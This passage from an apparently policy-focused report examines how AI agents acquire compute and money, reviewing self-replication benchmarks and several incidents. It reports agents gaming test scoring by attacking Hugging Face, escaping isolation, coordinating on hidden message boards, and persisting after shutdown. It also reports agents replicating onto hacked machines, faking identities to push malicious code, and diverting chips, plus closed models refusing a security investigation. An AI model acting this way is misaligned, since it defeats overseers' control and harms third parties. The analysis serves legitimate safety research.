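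Developers can instead weaken a model's dangerous skills before publishing it. Moonshot says it cut hacking data before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). This could make it harder for an agent to take computers without paying, at least until someone trained the skills back in. It would do little about an agent that earns its money, because such an agent would rely on the same programming and office skills that customers want.

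Supporters of open weights argue that defenders need them too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, some closed models refused to help investigate because of their safety rules. Hugging Face's staff ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines, used it to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions and contained the attack. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The Hugging Face case is good evidence that open models help skilled teams, but most potential victims don't have such a team.

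The other main argument is that closed models concentrate power. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) says they let a few companies and countries monopolise the benefits of AI. Xinhua is China's state news agency, and Chinese companies lead in open models, but others with different interests make similar arguments. Mozilla gives the example of a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that built speech models for a language with almost no commercial market. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among 25 organisations that signed a letter in July against restricting open models too early. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks open weights could spread power too widely. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, quotes his warning that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape".

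### Duties on hosts, hubs and sellers

Governments could regulate the companies that help people use the weights instead of restricting publication. A hub such as Hugging Face could ask people for identification before they download a very large model. This would record the first downloaders, but any of them could pass the file on, and an agent needs only one copy. A hub could do more by quickly removing versions modified for crime, though other sites might still offer them.

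Duties on hosts, the companies that sell access to a running model, look more useful. A host already has an account for each customer and can see how much the customer uses. A law could require it to verify the account holder, attach an ID to each agent and respond to complaints, which would restore most of what Chan and colleagues expect of a deployer. Running a large model alone is expensive, so many agents would have reason to use a host. The duty would have to apply to both open and closed models, or agents would move to whichever had weaker checks. Current policy has a similar gap. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk cover certain closed models but apparently no open ones.

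Hosts could not help control an agent that rents its own server or runs on a gaming card. For those agents, governments would have to accept that the weights are available and rely on banks, marketplaces and sellers of compute to refuse customers they cannot identify. These checks don't require agreement about which models are too dangerous to publish, and they also work against agents running on stolen weights. A policy on resource acquisition should put these checks first and duties on hosts second.

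The case for restricting releases is stronger where an agent can avoid the sellers. An agent that breaks into computers doesn't need an account, and better hacking skills would make breaking in easier. If open models continue to trail closed ones by four to seven months in these skills, computer owners will have about that long to fix the weaknesses a new closed model can find before open-weight agents can exploit them too.

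## What tests and incidents show about agents acquiring resources

Checks on customers matter most if agents can earn money but cannot easily take computers without paying. Researchers have tested both abilities, as well as whether agents can pass identity checks and keep copies of themselves running. Models improve so quickly that a test result can be out of date within months.

### RepliBench and its later scores

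In April 2025 the UK's AISI published RepliBench, a test with 20 families of tasks. They cover the steps an agent would need to take to copy itself without help, which are getting money and compute, taking a model's weights, installing them on another machine and keeping the copy running. Some tasks require the agent to pass a financial service's know-your-customer check or to buy compute from a cloud company.

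The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). This is a generous measure, because an agent that succeeds in only 7 percent of its attempts would meet it. Such an agent could get a server by applying to ten cloud companies, but it would do badly at a theft where a failed attempt alerts the owner. The RepliBench paper reported that models could rent servers but struggled to pass identity checks or set up copies that would last.

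AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 reports that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models had success rates above 60 percent. The leading models were best at getting money and compute, and weaker at copying themselves onto a machine and keeping access to it. AISI reports one score for each group of tasks, so the good results for money and compute don't show that agents could pass identity checks.

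AISI thought these models were unlikely to succeed outside a test. The tasks are simplified, and a real agent would have to complete several in a row without anyone noticing. An agent with a 60 percent chance of completing each of four steps, and no retries, would complete all four about 13 percent of the time.

*SOCK* (2025), which proposes another benchmark, criticises earlier self-replication tests for often omitting persistence, though RepliBench does test it. The paper also criticises them for giving too little attention to how an agent would fund its compute. An agent that can rent a server once may still be unable to pay for it every month.

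### Copies on machines that nobody rented

Agents can also take over a computer instead of renting one. Air and colleagues published a test of this in May 2026. They prepared a machine with a single security flaw and told an agent on another machine to break in and install an AI model, along with the software the model needs to act as an agent. They counted a run as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

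The table shows their results for three generations of Claude, leaving out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Released | Took full control of the machine | Transferred the weights | Made a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 97% | 97% | 81% |

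Opus 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 all broke in easily. Opus 4 usually failed to transfer the files, and Opus 4.5 usually transferred them but could not get the copy to work. Opus 4.6, released nine months after Opus 4, usually did both. The success rate of OpenAI's models rose from 0 percent with GPT-5 to 33 percent with GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4 refused the task in more than half of its runs.

The Claude and GPT agents copied Qwen, an open-weight model, because they had no access to their own weights. In some runs the agent downloaded Qwen from Hugging Face instead of copying the file it already had. The copies were therefore like the open-model helpers described in the previous section.

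After a single instruction, one of the smaller Qwen models also copied itself from a machine in Canada to one in the United States, then to Finland and then to India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The model runs on one A100 chip, which costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent.

No bank, registry or seller of compute could have blocked any of these copies, because the agents bought nothing. But the targets were much easier than most real ones. They had no defences beyond the flawed program, and each stored a password where an intruder could find it. The agents also did not have to find a machine to attack. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck in the real world is probably finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable chips.

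In the earlier calculation, a population of agents on captured machines grows if it takes new machines faster than owners recover the old ones. Air and colleagues measured only the copying time, which was 30 to 60 minutes per copy. For comparison, they cite a 2024 figure that companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. Fast copying would hardly matter if an agent needed a month to find each new target.

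The test also measured what agents can do when instructed, not whether they would do it unprompted. AISI reported in December 2025 that it had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves.

### Agents inside four AI companies

An agent at an AI company already has a large supply of chips nearby, and the company pays for them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have used such access to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their unedited reasoning. The companies also shared confidential information about how they used and monitored their agents.

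METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. The agents could not have made these deployments highly robust, so a company could probably have stopped them with strong countermeasures.

This finding is nine months old. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. The first round may also have been too favorable to the companies. Any of them could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it, and they could redact their own confidential information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not defend well and that mattered little to its conclusions.

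Payment checks and registers would do nothing about a deployment like this, or any other misuse of a developer's own chips, and only the developer could notice it.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents got out of OpenAI's systems while the company was testing tens of thousands of them on cybersecurity problems. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, and had accidentally given some of them impossible tasks.

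Wijk and Greenblatt, who had debated in 2024 how hard it would be to shut down rogue agents, investigated the case with Ajeya Cotra of METR. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could get a passing mark on tasks they could not solve.

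The intrusion into Hugging Face's systems lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face noticed it first, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an automated system that uses language models to detect suspicious activity. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July, a week after it ended.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face took whatever seemed useful for a task that people had set them. Nobody had told them to attack the company, and they were not trying to get rich. OpenAI describes agents using login details that people had accidentally exposed online, storing files in a stranger's account, and running programs through a cloud customer's application that did not require a login. The agents did not need to buy anything, so no payment or registry check stopped them.

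Identity checks on customers would not have helped, because the customers were real. The agents misused an application belonging to a legitimate client of the cloud company. On 19 July agents also created services in OpenAI's own cloud account, where a check would have correctly identified OpenAI as the customer. Credentials tied to a secret key, like those described in the section on identifiers, might have blocked the first step, but only until the agents also found the keys. They did find some keys once they were inside.

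The intrusion also bears on the argument that AIs running a company would guard its keys. These agents posted working logins for hundreds of others to use, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Wijk and colleagues found that many joined in partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Arbel and colleagues expect caution from agents that have property to lose and deal with agents whose goals differ from theirs. The agents on the message board had no property and mostly wanted the same thing, so the case does not refute them. But it suggests that copies of a model may share resources readily even without a common wallet, which would weaken limits set separately for each agent.

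The agents fell short at keeping themselves running. By the morning of 12 July many of their runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator the investigators identified, and activity dropped sharply. However, the group could partly survive losing members. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, OpenAI had deleted an earlier message board and revoked the agents' credentials, but agents built a new board by another method. OpenAI also says that on 19 July agents running on a different model regained high-level access using material that earlier agents had left behind. Shutting down every instance is therefore not enough if later ones can still use its files and passwords.

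OpenAI had full control of the hardware, so it could stop the model altogether. It did this on 25 July.

### False identities in a British test

Later that month, AISI gave agents running on seven models a cybersecurity challenge, with internet access and the developers' filters against hacking switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

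In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used their accounts to press one of the project's maintainers to accept the code. The maintainer refused. An agent also left behind accounts with instructions for using them, and later agents found and used the accounts.

This is the clearest evidence so far that an agent can create false identities on its own initiative. But an account on a code-sharing website is easy to open, so it shows little about whether the agent could have persuaded a bank that its invented people existed. It does show a weakness in reputation systems, since an account with a good record may pass from one agent to another without the website's operator knowing.

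AISI stopped the tests within an hour of discovering the problem on 28 July. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, and nobody had been watching the runs as they happened.

Experts disagree about how independently agents acted in such cases. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that people had built agents to hack and then put them in permissive environments: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, was more worried that agents from several developers kept choosing routes that nobody had authorised. AISI's evidence supports both views. Some of its instructions wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the means to solve it properly.

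Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wants a system that makes people accountable for what their agents do. In the OpenAI and AISI cases, the responsible organisation was easy to identify once someone had traced the activity. But both organisations took days to notice it, even though they had money, expertise and good reason to avoid embarrassment. A registered sponsor with less expertise could easily take longer to notice.

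### Agents that people told to make money

The evidence on lawful earning comes mostly from small businesses set up as experiments. In 2025 Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs had a version of Claude run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes Claude's instructions, which were to "generate profits" and not to let its balance fall below zero.

The shop lost money at first, but Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that newer models, better tools and stricter procedures largely eliminated loss-making weeks. Requiring the agent to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them helped. A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. It approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused, which Anthropic attributes partly to both agents running on the same model. Sponsors who plan to supervise one agent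 with another may have the same problem.

The agents were also easy to mislead. They were ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a later date for a fixed price until an employee pointed out that American law bans such contracts. In one message, the chief executive reported quarterly revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and miscalculated the difference by more than $60.

People delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. The agent had no way to pay suppliers, so a human checked each purchase. The experiment therefore tested whether an agent could trade sensibly, but not whether it could pass a payment firm's checks.

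Andon Labs later gave an agent called Luna a shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease, a $100,000 budget and a credit card, according to NDTV's *Andon Market*. Luna hired two people to work there. Andon Labs is their legal employer (Fortune, 2026) and guarantees their pay. A misaligned agent in Luna's position would already have everything a shell company is supposed to provide.

An AI agent can trade on financial markets without a shop or staff. In autumn 2025 the company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. After about two weeks, two had made a profit and four had lost money. The trial was too short to tell skill from luck, and the models did not have to raise their own capital.

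Other people have told agents to cover their own costs. The reported results are poor, but they come from unaudited posts published under the agents' own names. *12 Days as an Autonomous AI Agent* (kai-agent-free, 2026) describes an agent that started in February with a server and about $10 of cryptocurrency and earned nothing in 12 days. The blog samiopenlife reports $50 of income in 79 days against $2,370 of spending, or about two cents for each dollar spent. In the earlier growth calculation, an agent had to earn more than a dollar for each dollar of compute to avoid shrinking, even without controls.

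Part of the second agent's trouble was access. One website suspended its account without giving a reason, an access key for another service stopped working, and a marketplace meant for AI agents rejected all its bids. Agents may seem less able to earn money than they are because platforms turn them away.

Both of these agents had a person who set the goal and paid the bills. In March 2026, Qu and colleagues still described agents that sustain themselves economically as an "emerging prospect". The agent that diverted chips to mine cryptocurrency during training at Alibaba came closer to gathering resources independently than any of the agents running shops, because nobody had asked it to make money.

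### Where the agents got stuck

| Test or incident | What people supplied | Where agents got stuck | Is this still the obstacle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepliBench, 2025 | Simplified tasks | Identity checks and persistence | Unknown for identity; less so for persistence |
| METR, February to March 2026 | The developers' chips | Surviving strong countermeasures | Probably less than it was |
| Air and colleagues, May 2026 | Weak targets and their addresses | Nowhere in most Opus 4.6 runs; the test left out finding targets | Finding targets probably still is |
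| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's chips | Persistence, once their runs ended | Yes, while developers control the hardware |
| AISI's incident, July 2026 | Compute and internet access | A person who refused to be persuaded | Yes, but only where a careful person checks |
| Office shop, 2025 | Stock, payments and a legal identity | Earning, in the first phase | Much less with newer models |
| Self-funding agents, 2026 | A server and starting money | Earning, partly because platforms refused them | Probably, for an agent with no backing |

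Persistence has changed fastest. In 2025 it was among the weakest skills in AISI's tests, but by early 2026 a model could usually install a working copy of itself on an easy target. Keeping that copy running while the target's owner tries to remove it is harder, and none of these tests measured this for more than a few hours.

Agents can also take over computers more easily than before, but only badly protected ones. An agent that cannot find enough of these still has to earn money to rent compute. Models have improved at ordinary paid work since the self-funding experiments, so low earnings are a poor safeguard.

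Most of the proposed controls depend on identity checks, yet there is less evidence about how agents fare at this step than at any other. In the shops, a company had already passed the checks before the agent started work. In the intrusions, agents used other people's accounts or websites that required very little information. Researchers could test this step by repeating the shell company experiment with agents, in cooperation with a few banks and cloud companies. Each agent would try to open an account with a budget but no human help. The researchers would record which check, if any, stopped it, and would need to repeat the test with each new generation of models.
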